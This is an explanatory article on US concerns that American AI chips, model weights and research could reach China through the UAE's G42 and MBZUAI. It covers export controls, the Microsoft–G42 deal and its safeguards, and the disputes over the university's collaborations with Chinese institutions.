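# US Scrutiny of the UAE's AI Institutions over Ties to China: MBZUAI, G42 and Access to Advanced Chips

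## How G42 and MBZUAI came under suspicion, 2018 to January 2024

Group 42 Holding, known as G42, is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, or MBZUAI, is a state-funded research university in the same city. From 2023 on, US officials, members of Congress and policy analysts asked whether American AI chips or know-how could reach China through either one. The dispute began with G42 and extended to MBZUAI in January 2024 through one passage in a congressional letter about the company.

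### The company and the university

G42 was founded in 2018. The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, reports that its founder was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. He has chaired the company since 2021, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy. He is its controlling shareholder, according to Gordon (2023), in *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*. The other known investors at the end of 2023 were Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm. By 2023 G42 had an Arabic language model, a health care company, a genome-sequencing programme and a surveillance software business, along with agreements with Microsoft and OpenAI.

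G42's chief executive is Peng Xiao. According to Mazzetti and Wong (2023), in the New York Times article *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China*, Xiao earned degrees in Hawaii and Washington in the 1990s, then spent fifteen years at MicroStrategy, a Virginia technology firm, where his last post was chief technology officer. He moved to Abu Dhabi around 2015 and later gave up his US citizenship for Emirati citizenship.

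MBZUAI came a year after G42. Abu Dhabi's then ruler created it by law in 2019, according to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI board change signals new phase in university's development*. That October, the emirate announced it as a graduate university devoted solely to AI, with full scholarships for every student. The UAE had made AI a national priority in 2017, hoping to build an industry that could replace some of its oil income, and it needed people to work in it. Eric Xing, a longtime professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, became president at the end of 2020, and MBZUAI (2020) scheduled its first classes for January 2021. *What Eric Xing's Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Xing has called the university "Bell Labs plus a university" and an ambassador for American research norms.

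Several people have held positions at both institutions. Xiao was among the university's first trustees and kept his seat when Sheikh Tahnoon reconstituted the board in February 2025, according to MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025). The new board also includes G42's general counsel, and the board's chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, is a director of G42. Two Beijing-based members of the original board, the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee, are not on the new one.

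MBZUAI and G42 also have a partly shared origin. According to the university's founding press release, in Zawya's *Abu Dhabi announces the establishment of the Mohamed bin Zayed University*, an Abu Dhabi laboratory called the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence would have a role in supervising doctoral students and developing the curriculum. A conference biography, SIGGRAPH Asia's *Ling Shao*, credits the computer scientist Ling Shao with founding both Inception and MBZUAI. Shao was Inception's chief executive from 2018 to 2021 and the university's provost for the last two of those years. The analyst Cheryl Yu writes that Shao and Inception "incubated" MBZUAI, according to EurAsian Times' *US-China Rivalry Engulfs UAE's Artificial Intelligence University*. Inception later became part of G42. These links do not make the university a subsidiary of G42, since it has its own founding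 law and board and receives public money.

### How US chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on sending sensitive American goods abroad. An exporter that wants to ship a controlled item applies to BIS for a licence. BIS can refuse or approve the shipment with conditions on how the recipient uses the item.

Export controls on chips depend on computing performance and destination. *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (Dent and Rumley, 2024) describes two steps. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of high-end chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese buyers could still combine several weaker chips into a powerful system or obtain high-end chips through another country. In October 2023 the department tightened the rules against both practices and began requiring a licence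 from BIS to export advanced chips to the UAE and other Gulf states, even if no Chinese party was involved in the sale.

The Entity List, by contrast, applies to the recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can list a company, research institution or person where "specific and articulable facts" give reasonable cause to believe that the party is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard doesn't require proof of a past violation. A committee of several departments, chaired by Commerce, makes the decisions. Suppliers to a listed party need a licence for US-controlled items, which BIS often refuses. Dent and Rumley point out that listing G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, could unsettle the whole relationship between the US and UAE governments.

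### Why a third country matters

China can benefit from an American chip in the UAE in three ways, and each calls for a different safeguard.

The simplest risk is diversion, in which someone ships the hardware on to a buyer the licence doesn't cover. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), then chaired by the Republican Mike Gallagher, warned that American hardware and software at G42 were at "significant risk for diversion" to the company's affiliates in China. Inspectors can look for diversion by checking that the chips are still where they should be.

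That check does not work against remote access, in which the chips stay in Abu Dhabi and a Chinese customer uses them over a network, as with any cloud service. China had already got around earlier US restrictions through cloud services and foreign subsidiaries, according to Axios' *Lawmakers push for AI chip restrictions to counter China* (2025). To prevent remote access, a supplier has to know who its customers are, who owns them and what they run.

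Knowledge can move without chips when a researcher changes jobs, a student goes home, two laboratories write a paper together, or an engineer explains how to train a large model efficiently. In July 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) and the Select Committee asked for an intelligence assessment covering "so-called intangibles such as research and engineering advancements" as well as hardware. This concern applies most to universities. It is also the hardest to police, because much of the exchange is lawful and a good deal of it appears in public journals.

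US officials had particular reasons to think about these routes in the UAE. China is the country's largest trading partner, with non-oil trade above $70 billion in 2022, and the Emirati telecoms company Etisalat hired Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker under US sanctions, to build its 5G towers. In 2021 US authorities said that China was building a military facility at an Abu Dhabi port, a few miles from a base that American forces use. Emirati officials insisted that the work was civilian and said that they had stopped it. The Washington Institute says the episode helped derail a sale of American F-35 fighter jets to the UAE. Mazzetti and Wong report that US agencies began to look closely at Xiao and G42 around the time of the F-35 talks. Emirati leaders said openly that they had no interest in choosing between the great powers.

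### What worried US officials about G42

Much of the case against G42 rested on public information. Using corporate records and press releases, The Wire China found two G42 subsidiaries, in Shanghai and Beijing. G42's chief investment officer ran both. He was a former executive of Yitu, an AI company that the US government had sanctioned in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs. G42 had also bought stakes in Chinese firms, including the 3D-printing company HeyGears, where Xiao was vice chairman. In 2023, G42's investment fund took a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

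G42's health business also had ties to Chinese companies. In 2020 G42 ran a Covid vaccine trial with the state-owned company Sinopharm and announced a virus-detection laboratory with BGI, a genetics company. The UAE donated tens of thousands of BGI's tests to the state of Nevada, but US officials warned Nevada not to use them because they feared China would collect Americans' genetic information. In March 2023 G42 partnered with BGI again, on the Emirati genome programme. That same month, the US Commerce Department put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List.

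Xiao's earlier career also raised suspicion. From 2015 he led Pegasus (unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name), a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati surveillance company that had hired former American intelligence officials. Pegasus opened a Beijing subsidiary with Xiao as executive director, and in 2017 it agreed with Huawei to develop public-safety technology. Xiao and G42 were also involved in ToTok, a messaging app that used a Chinese company's technology. US intelligence agencies concluded that the UAE government used the app to spy on its users, but company representatives denied that they had built it for that purpose. ToTok is much stronger evidence of G42's closeness to Emirati intelligence than of its ties to China.

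On 27 November 2023, Mazzetti and Wong reported that the CIA and other intelligence agencies had issued classified warnings about G42's work with Huawei and other large Chinese companies. The agencies had also noted that Chinese firms helped to build G42's underlying technology infrastructure. Officials feared that American technology could pass through the company to China. Two people familiar with the intelligence reports said the agencies had also warned that the genetic data of millions of people, including Americans, could reach the Chinese government. The CIA had produced a profile of Xiao, but the reporters could not establish what it concluded. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had raised G42 with Sheikh Tahnoon at the White House in June 2023, and American officials had mentioned possible sanctions.

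Most of this came from anonymous sources. A White House spokeswoman spoke on the record of "strong concerns" about China's pursuit of US technology but declined to discuss G42. The officials were describing a danger, and Mazzetti and Wong reported no case in which American technology had gone from G42 to China. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, said on the record that the company was moving away from a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware", and that in late 2022 it had begun talks with Microsoft about a replacement.

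Two days later Xiao told a Fortune conference in Abu Dhabi that he had not finished reading the article. He said G42 kept its American partners' data safe but, according to Gordon, conceded that once data or models are in a customer's hands, "you don't have that type of control anymore". That is close to the concern about remote access. In December he announced that G42 would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers.

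### The Gallagher letter and G42's denial

The announcement didn't satisfy Gallagher. On 3 January 2024 he wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, asking that BIS examine whether G42 and a list of its subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List. He wanted a detailed explanation by 2 February for any that did not.

The list has 13 names, as AFP's *US lawmaker calls for probe of UAE tech firm over China ties* (2024) also reports. Five are DarkMatter companies in Chinese cities. Another five belong to G42: the Inception Institute, the surveillance business Presight AI, the health company Hayat BioTech and the two Chinese subsidiaries. The other three are Pegasus's Beijing arm, HeyGears and YeeCall, the company behind ToTok's technology. MBZUAI is not on the list, but Gallagher asked BIS in a separate passage to look into the university's connections.

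Gallagher's broadest charge was that G42 "works extensively" with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies, but he identified no military unit or intelligence agency it had worked with. He was more specific about the partners already under US restrictions, arguing that BGI could use G42's computing power to analyse genetic data it had already collected, and that Huawei could use G42 to obtain the advanced hardware and cloud services that export controls were meant to deny it.

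The evidence is of mixed quality. For Pegasus, BGI and the Nevada tests, Gallagher relied on press reports that anyone can check. But he attributed the claim that Xiao "operates and is affiliated with" a network of companies that support China's military and its human rights abuses to "documents reviewed by the Committee", which the committee did not publish with the letter. The Wire China's work confirms that such a network existed, but it doesn't establish what the companies did for the Chinese military, which is what an Entity List decision would depend on.

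Gallagher also relied on unpublished committee documents for part of what he wrote about Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 and set up a state-backed AI institute in Beijing. He cited published work for Zhu's US defence funding and simultaneous membership of a Chinese talent programme, but cited the committee's documents for Zhu's joint research with Inception, which is the link to G42. The committee's press summary, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), accuses Zhu of stealing American research, which Gallagher did not do in the letter itself.

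G42 replied on 11 January in its *Statement on the New York Times article*, which "categorically" denied the allegations about ties to the Chinese government and its "military industrial complex". The company acknowledged partnerships with some Chinese companies, which it called standard practice in the industry, and said that its strategy in advanced technologies since 2022 had been to align with American partners and not engage with Chinese companies. It said that it complied with all applicable laws.

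G42's denial was general and did not address the 13 companies or the claims about Huawei and BGI individually. Its date of 2022 is also hard to reconcile with the ByteDance stake and the renewed BGI partnership, both from 2023, unless "advanced technologies" excludes social media and genomics. Still, the two sides disagreed less about the facts than their language suggests. Both accepted that G42 had Chinese business partners, but they differed over what such a partnership implies. Gallagher stated his premise bluntly a month later, when he welcomed the news that G42 had sold its holdings in Chinese companies: "There is no such thing as a private company in China." Anyone who accepts that will read every commercial tie as a tie to the Chinese state, while others will want evidence about each partner. Most of that evidence, if it exists, is classified or in the committee's files.

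No public answer from the Commerce Department to Gallagher's request has surfaced, though the department may have replied in private. Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024), which covered his February statement after the deadline had passed, mentions no answer, and neither did the two House committees when they recalled his letter in July. If BIS did carry out the examination, it did not lead to a listing for G42. In July 2026 the bureau instead gave the company access to advanced American AI technology without a licence, as The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported.

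## Microsoft's investment in G42 and its conditions, December 2023 to December 2024

Before Gallagher wrote to Raimondo, G42 had reached an understanding with BIS in 2023 that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punitive measures, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). G42 then announced a break with its Chinese suppliers and the sale of its Chinese investments. In April 2024, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42.

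### The break with Chinese suppliers and investments

In December 2023, Xiao said publicly that G42 would phase out hardware purchases from Huawei, which had supplied servers and other equipment for its data centres. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times (Confino, 2023). He also gave a commercial reason, saying that Chinese companies were "not leaders in this domain".

*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, provides the best evidence that G42 removed Chinese equipment already in use as well as ending purchases. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote it with three other researchers after a visit in late 2024. G42 representatives told them that the company was scrapping Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one admitted that much of the hardware had already lost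 considerable value. Microsoft officials said that their own staff had visited G42's sites and watched Huawei equipment being removed. Both companies wanted Washington to believe this, and the UAE government paid travel costs for some members of the delegation. Still, an account from Microsoft's staff is stronger evidence than G42's word alone. The researchers found it peculiar that China, which has retaliated against other countries for similar removals, raised no public objection.

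The sale of the investments is much less clear. 42XFund, G42's $10 billion technology investment arm, said in February 2024 that it had "divested from all its investments in China", according to the Financial Times' *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*. The fund would not discuss individual deals. Two unnamed people said the sale included its ByteDance shares, and the $100 million usually cited for that stake is an estimate by the data provider PitchBook. A G42 representative later told the CSIS researchers that the company had "willingly" sold its holdings in ByteDance, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor in November 2023. The claim that G42 sold willingly is hard to reconcile with an understanding reached under threat of punitive measures.

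In July 2024 Bloomberg (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that 42XFund still held stakes in units of ByteDance and of the Chinese online retailer JD.com. A G42 subsidiary had managed the fund until then, according to EnterpriseAM, and an Abu Dhabi investment firm called Lunate now took over. Lunate belongs to International Holding Company, a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs and whose majority owner is Royal Group, his private investment firm and G42's parent. The exposure to China had therefore moved from G42 to another part of Sheikh Tahnoon's businesses.

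The February statement is hard to reconcile with the July report, because the fund itself claimed to have sold everything. It may have sold some holdings and kept others, but Bloomberg named no outside buyer, and the fund's representatives did not respond to its questions. CSIS called the transfer "more of a reorganization than true divestment". It is unclear whether G42 broke a promise, because Bloomberg could not establish what the company had agreed to do with these assets.

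A minority stake in ByteDance gives its owner a share of ByteDance's profits but doesn't let ByteDance use G42's chips. For anyone worried about diversion or remote access, the concession on Huawei equipment was therefore the more important one. Gallagher, however, had objected to the investments because he thought they financed the Chinese state, and a change of manager would not address that objection.

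### What the companies published and what reporters learned

Microsoft and G42 announced their deal in mid-April 2024, after a year of talks that included officials of the US and UAE governments, according to Taipei Times (2024). Microsoft would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. A single board seat lets Microsoft follow the company's decisions but not control them. The companies did not disclose the size of the stake (Al-Monitor, 2024), so outsiders can't tell how much voting power it carries.

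G42 also agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This has a security purpose, because Microsoft can monitor and secure a platform that it runs. Microsoft would also get much of its investment back through G42's Azure fees, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf*. The two companies would support a $1 billion fund to train developers in the region, which has no evident bearing on the security dispute.

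The security conditions are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Microsoft described as binding and developed in close consultation with both governments. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists its subjects as cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Neither description reproduces any of the agreement's clauses, and the full text is not known to be public. Public knowledge of the specific obligations comes mostly from The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*, published as the companies announced the partnership, and *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad* (Nellis, 2024), a Reuters report based on an interview and published a month later.

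| Term of the deal | How it became public |
|---|---|
| $1.5 billion for a minority stake | Microsoft announced it |
| Board seat for Brad Smith | Microsoft announced it |
| Move of G42's essential systems to Azure | Microsoft announced it |
| $1 billion fund for developers | Microsoft announced it |
| Compliance with US and international trade and security laws | Microsoft announced it |
| Removal of Huawei equipment | The New York Times reported it; representatives of both companies later described it to CSIS |
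| Microsoft's power to audit G42's use of its technology | The New York Times reported it |
| No use of the technology for surveillance | The New York Times reported it |
| Permission needed before G42 shares the technology with other governments or militaries | The New York Times reported it |
| Customer checks by G42, and no training of AI models by Chinese firms | Microsoft executives told Nellis |
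| Financial penalties for breaches, through arbitration in London | Microsoft told Nellis |

Almost everything that directly concerns China is in the lower half of the table. The published commitment to obey US trade law adds little, because G42 had to obey it anyway to receive American technology. The last two rows are more reliable than the four above them because their information comes from one of the parties. The New York Times named no source for the audit power or the surveillance ban, though its reporters had interviewed both Smith and Raimondo.

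### Who can enforce the agreement

Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is a contract between two companies. Nellis reported that each company gives security assurances to its own government, but that no direct agreement between the US and the UAE covered the transfer of the technology. Raimondo said only that her department had been "extensively briefed" and was comfortable with the terms.

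Microsoft is responsible for enforcing the agreement. If G42 breaks it, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and take the claim to arbitration in London, which avoids having to sue in the UAE, where G42's chairman is the national security adviser. Microsoft could also seize G42's assets in many other countries. These remedies are serious on paper, but Microsoft would be using them against a company that it partly owns, that pays it for cloud services and on whose board its president sits. Microsoft does have its own reasons to act, since the technology at risk is largely its own and it needs the Commerce Department's goodwill for future exports. However, a penalty would come only after a breach and couldn't recover a stolen copy of an AI model.

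The US government's power came mostly from its ability to refuse export licences or put G42 on the Entity List, rather than from the contract. Smith described the provisions for Raimondo's approval as "informal" and told Nellis that, with her in office, it was clear what she approved or rejected. Such an arrangement depends on who holds the office. The unpublished text may give officials a right to inspect or receive reports, but nobody outside the negotiations can check.

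### The dispute in Washington

Supporters of the deal presented Microsoft as an alternative to Chinese suppliers. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in June 2024, the White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra called Microsoft's role as an alternative to Huawei "generally a positive development" (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*). He said that Washington wanted trusted digital infrastructure in countries where it had a strong military or economic presence. Raimondo had been blunter in April, saying that nobody could be "both in China's camp and our camp" on emerging technology. Microsoft executives later told the CSIS researchers that Chinese companies would have built the UAE's AI infrastructure if Microsoft had not.

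That argument supports selling the UAE some technology but doesn't settle how much, and most of the criticism concerned a second phase of the deal that the companies had not yet negotiated. In the first phase, G42 would sell Microsoft services that ran on chips in Microsoft's own UAE data centre. Raimondo told The New York Times that the agreement did not authorise the transfer of AI models or of the processors needed to develop them. In May, however, Smith told Nellis that a second phase could include exporting chips and model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds to a question. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

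Members of Congress also received conflicting accounts of who was in charge of the deal. In the Politico article *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024), a Republican staff member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee recalled that Commerce had called it "a totally commercial transaction" while Microsoft had said it was Raimondo's idea. A Commerce spokesperson said that the department's authority over the deal was limited to export controls and that several departments would review any future decision. A senior official said that the White House encouraged American firms to explore the UAE but did not vet the terms of particular contracts. Another Commerce official denied the staff member's claim that Raimondo had already promised G42 its licences.

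Commerce's answer was legally correct, but it exposed a gap in export controls. The department could refuse a licence for chips, but no US regulation at the time restricted the export of AI models. The main safeguard for the models, the most valuable item in the second phase, would therefore have been the contract that Congress had not seen.

Opinion did not split strictly by party or by attitude to China. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat on the Select Committee, had "complete confidence" in the administration's checks. Mark Warner, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, supported such deals in principle but wanted protection for American intellectual property. His Republican counterpart, Marco Rubio, accused the Commerce Department of pushing companies into deals that could endanger national security. Bloomberg also reported doubts at the Pentagon that G42 would ever separate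 completely from China.

On 10 July 2024 Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor at the Select Committee, wrote to Jake Sullivan to request a National Intelligence Council assessment of the ties of G42 and its affiliates to the Chinese Communist Party, military and state (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They wanted the results before G42 received any technology, services or research, and a briefing on the safeguards before the second phase. They accepted that Microsoft was restricting transfers in the first phase, but said the second would need "significantly more robust" protections.

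The two chairmen pointed out that the UAE's president had recently discussed AI cooperation in Beijing, as Chinese state media had reported. They also alleged, more seriously, that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to organisations working to evade US sanctions and export controls, but they named no organisation and cited no source. The request for an assessment was a reasonable way to test the allegation, but the letter adds little to Gallagher's evidence.

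Microsoft replied that national security would remain "a principal priority", and a National Security Council spokesperson said that Sullivan looked forward to further discussion, according to *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal* (Alper and Bing, 2024). The spokesperson did not commit the administration to the assessment. The Chinese embassy accused the US of undermining Chinese companies on "trumped-up security grounds". Later that month, an unnamed congressional spokesperson told Alper, of Reuters, that the Emirati ambassador had "personally intervened" to stop the Select Committee's staff from meeting G42 and Emirati officials.

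### From transferring technology to leasing it

On 1 August 2024 Politico reported that Microsoft was scaling back the partnership because of G42's ties to China, according to Benzinga's *Microsoft scales back AI partnership with Emirati firm* (2024). NBC DFW's *The Middle East Microsoft, OpenAI partner mired in national security controversy* cites Politico's story as saying that Microsoft now planned to lease its AI products to G42 instead of transferring chips and intellectual property. Neither company answered requests for comment. The change would have affected the planned second phase, since Raimondo had said in April that the existing agreement authorised no such transfers.

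Leasing leaves Microsoft in possession of the chips and model weights it supplies. If G42 owned the chips, it could decide who used them, move them to another building or sell them, and Microsoft could only pursue a claim afterwards. Weights are harder to protect because they are a file that a thief can copy, and Microsoft can't recall the copy. Encryption didn't solve this problem, since weights had to be readable while a model was running, and Smith thought a technical solution was at least a year away. He had considered a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with restricted entry. Under a lease, Microsoft can keep both chips and weights in a facility it operates, while G42 sends requests over a network and receives the model's output. Microsoft can then limit or switch off the service.

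This does less to prevent remote access, because G42 can resell Microsoft's services. Microsoft would depend on its own audits and G42's customer checks to spot a Chinese user. Theft also remains possible. CSIS researchers toured a data centre that G42 had built for Microsoft and found security typical of American commercial sites, which protects better against ordinary crime than against an attack by a state. The New York Times noted that a US review board had recently criticised Microsoft sharply over a hack in which Chinese attackers accessed senior officials' data.

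The first known chip licence under the partnership followed the same division of roles. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported on 7 December that the US government had approved exports to a facility in the UAE that Microsoft, not G42, would operate. One source dated the approval to September. Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and anyone on the Entity List. The ban also covered people working for any organisation headquartered in China, wherever those people were. The licence also prohibited using the chips to train models for people from the embargoed countries. Microsoft and Commerce declined to comment, so these terms too rest on unnamed sources. If the sources were right, Microsoft now had a direct obligation to the US government to maintain some of the safeguards that it had previously only been able to demand from G42.

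## The case against MBZUAI and the university's reply, 2024 to 2026

MBZUAI's part in the dispute began with one paragraph of Gallagher's January 2024 letter. As chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, he asked BIS to investigate whether G42 and Xiao were using their connections with the university, Carnegie Mellon and a start-up called Petuum to "facilitate illicit technology transfer". Eric Xing is MBZUAI's president, a professor at Carnegie Mellon and the founder of Petuum.

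Gallagher based his argument on a chain of relationships. G42 had signed a research partnership with Petuum in June 2023. The Chinese internet company Tencent was a leading early investor in Petuum and ran laboratories in China jointly with Huawei. Xing and Xiao both held positions at MBZUAI, which Gallagher said had "extensive relationships" with Chinese universities that the US restricts as military end-users. He also quoted an article in Chinese state media in which the university's chairman hoped that MBZUAI would become another example of the UAE and China working together. Citing unpublished committee documents, he added that Xing had for decades known Song-Chun Zhu, the computer scientist who left Los Angeles for Beijing.

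None of this involves a particular chip, program or piece of research going to China. Gallagher also overstated Xiao's role, since a trustee does not hold an "executive leadership" position. His most serious point was about relationships with military-linked universities, but he did not name the universities. Later that year Cheryl Yu, a China analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, published two articles that did.

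### Honours, company agreements and chips

Yu used public material: the university's website, Chinese company and university pages, lists of honours and published papers. Her first article appeared in an August 2024 issue of the foundation's journal (Hope, Yu and colleagues, 2024) and covered MBZUAI's leaders, commercial partners and computers. Xing answered it in a letter to the foundation. After the second article, he replied again on 12 September in MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024).

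Yu listed nine current or former leaders and advisers with "potential" connections to Chinese technology transfer. Xing was on the list because a Beijing talent-recruitment official had named him a "Zhongguancun Overseas Strategic Scientist" in 2017. Xing replied that this was a one-time honour, given at a Silicon Valley event co-sponsored by a California city government. He said it came with no pay, travel or duties, and that scholars at Stanford, Berkeley and MIT had also received it. He said that Andrew Yao, one of the two Beijing-based trustees, had had no involvement since 2020 and that Yao's Chinese government award dated from 2005. The other, Kai-Fu Lee, had a seat on the board of a Chinese science ministry think tank, which Xing described as one of Lee's many international affiliations.

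Yu's list includes people with only slight ties to China. Two trustees, from MIT and Oxford, are on it only because they hold honorary professorships at Chinese universities. The list also includes an adviser with more substantial ties, who belonged to a provincial branch of the Thousand Talents recruitment plan and sat on an AI strategy committee under the science ministry. Xing said the university had no record of this adviser attending a meeting and had ended the appointment, but he did not say when.

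The article also reported that Xing was a co-investigator on a $4 million research grant from the US Defense Department and intelligence community. Xing replied that the money supported his work at Carnegie Mellon and that he had disclosed both appointments to the universities and the funding agencies. Those institutions could check his claim, and Yu offered no evidence against it. Neither of Xing's replies mentioned Petuum, although Yu had reported that its investors included an arm of the Suzhou city government.

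Yu's evidence on companies is more concrete. In March 2023 MBZUAI signed a five-year agreement with Beijing Infinite Brain Technology for a joint laboratory on digital therapies for the brain. The same month it partnered with BioMap, a company founded by the chief executive of the Chinese search firm Baidu, to open a biocomputing laboratory. Huawei had supported some people affiliated with the university and given them computing time for their research. Xing said that he had never dealt with the Chinese government or state enterprises over the university's policy, partnerships or sponsorship. His denial doesn't cover Huawei and BioMap, which are formally private companies. Still, Huawei was supplying computing power to researchers in Abu Dhabi, while Washington was worried about transfers in the other direction. It is unclear whether Huawei received unpublished results in return.

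Yu also argued that the university "perfectly" matched a 2017 Chinese government plan for joint research centres in countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Xing pointed out that the UAE had founded MBZUAI by its own decree and appointed a minister for AI in 2017. Two governments that want AI research will have similar plans, so the match is weak evidence that China directed the university.

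The charge that bore most directly on US law concerned chips. On its website, MBZUAI advertised more than 800 Nvidia graphics processors, including 400 A100s. Yu wrote that the US had banned the A100 in October 2022, and in her conclusion she referred to "chips that violate current US export controls". Xing said the university had bought its chips "through legal channels" and complied with US controls.

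The dates favour Xing but don't settle the matter. The October 2022 restrictions applied to sales to China, and the general licence requirement for the UAE came only in October 2023. Before then, a supplier could ordinarily sell A100s to a university in Abu Dhabi without a licence. Neither Yu nor Xing said when the chips were bought. Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced in October 2022 that it was building a supercomputer for MBZUAI, which is consistent with an early purchase but doesn't establish when the university acquired the 400 chips. Owning A100s in Abu Dhabi was not in itself a violation, and Yu is more careful in her summary than in her conclusion, describing them as chips under export controls "to the PRC".

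### Joint papers and the movement of researchers

The second article, *MBZUAI Partners With US Tech, Collaborates With PLA Scientists* (Yu, 2024), gave the names missing from Gallagher's letter. Yu found that MBZUAI researchers had worked with scientists at all of the Seven Sons of National Defense, seven Chinese universities that have close ties to the defence industry and are on the Entity List. They had also written papers with people at four People's Liberation Army (PLA) institutions, including the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Sciences.

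Her appendix gives 22 examples from the Seven Sons, 17 of which had Chinese funding. Some concern network security, such as detecting an intruder moving between computers on a network, and others concern general problems in computer vision and machine learning. A paper with the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Sciences proposed a way to find faults in networks of connected devices. Yu described this work as "upstream" of military uses and acknowledged that much of it was theoretical. Two American companies were also involved, Google in one of the papers with Beihang University and Microsoft in one with the Harbin Institute of Technology.

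One professor had written at least 167 journal articles with co-authors at Chinese institutions. Thirty-one of them involved people at "PLA-affiliated" universities. Yu's notes define that term to include the Seven Sons, which are civilian universities under the defence-industry authority, so the 31 papers are not all with military academies. She describes the professor's collaborations as a long history but gives no start date for the count, so some of the papers may predate the professor's time at MBZUAI.

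Researchers moved in both directions. In October 2019 Ling Shao, then the university's chief executive, visited the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, to promote MBZUAI's scholarships. Two researchers later left MBZUAI for posts at other Seven Sons universities. One assistant professor held a position at Harbin while working at MBZUAI, but the biography on MBZUAI's website did not mention it. That omission is harder to defend as ordinary academic practice than a joint paper, because Xing's defense of the university rests on transparency. It doesn't prove concealment, since the professor may have told the university privately.

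In *Silicon Oasis*, an anonymous contribution to the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025, Masa Rick counted 25 people from mainland China among MBZUAI's 77 faculty members. An admissions officer had privately told the writer that about 30% of students were also from the mainland. Masa Rick concluded that Chinese researchers "dominate" the faculty, although they made up only about a third of it. According to the accompanying list of degrees, 13 of the 25 had earned their doctorates at American universities before moving to Abu Dhabi, and another had done so in a joint American and Chinese programme. Only one had earned a doctorate entirely in mainland China, at one of the Seven Sons, and one more had done so in Hong Kong. Masa Rick suggests that American suspicion of Chinese scientists helped drive the US-trained researchers to Abu Dhabi.

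The same article cites the university's claim that 80% of its graduates stay in the UAE, some of them at G42 companies. If that is right, MBZUAI sends far more graduates to Emirati employers than to Chinese ones.

*MBZUAI University Ties to China and Russia* (2025), by the research firm Exovera, extended the concern to Russia. It pointed to faculty members with long-standing affiliations with VisionLabs and DATADVANCE, which it described as Russian defence-related firms. Like Yu, Exovera described a possible route, warning that the UAE could become a "pass through" point between American researchers and sanctioned organisations, and that future cooperation "may inadvertently facilitate" transfers.

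Xing responded to the second article in general terms. He said that such affiliations and joint appearances were standard among leading academics, that he and his colleagues had maintained contacts of this kind for decades, and that suspicion could lead to people being targeted for their ethnicity or schooling. He did not discuss the military institutions or say whether MBZUAI restricts work with them.

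### Whether the evidence shows a transfer

A joint paper proves that its authors exchanged ideas. Once a journal publishes it, anyone can read the results, including in Beijing, and US export controls generally don't cover published research. Anything controlled would have to be unpublished technical information or the use of the university's computers. An MBZUAI researcher could, for instance, run experiments on the campus A100s for a co-author at a military university, who would benefit from the chips without logging in. Yu called it "plausible" that the chips were helping to develop Chinese military capabilities, but she did not connect any of the papers to the chips. Machine-learning papers often list the hardware used, so someone could at least begin to check for a connection.

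Joint work with Chinese laboratories is also common at other universities. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) names MIT, Stanford and Oxford among universities that had collaborated extensively with Chinese laboratories embedded in the country's surveillance apparatus. It cites a 2022 MIT collaboration on optics that was partly funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This supports Xing's claim that MBZUAI behaves like other universities, but it does not rebut critics who think the other universities should stop too.

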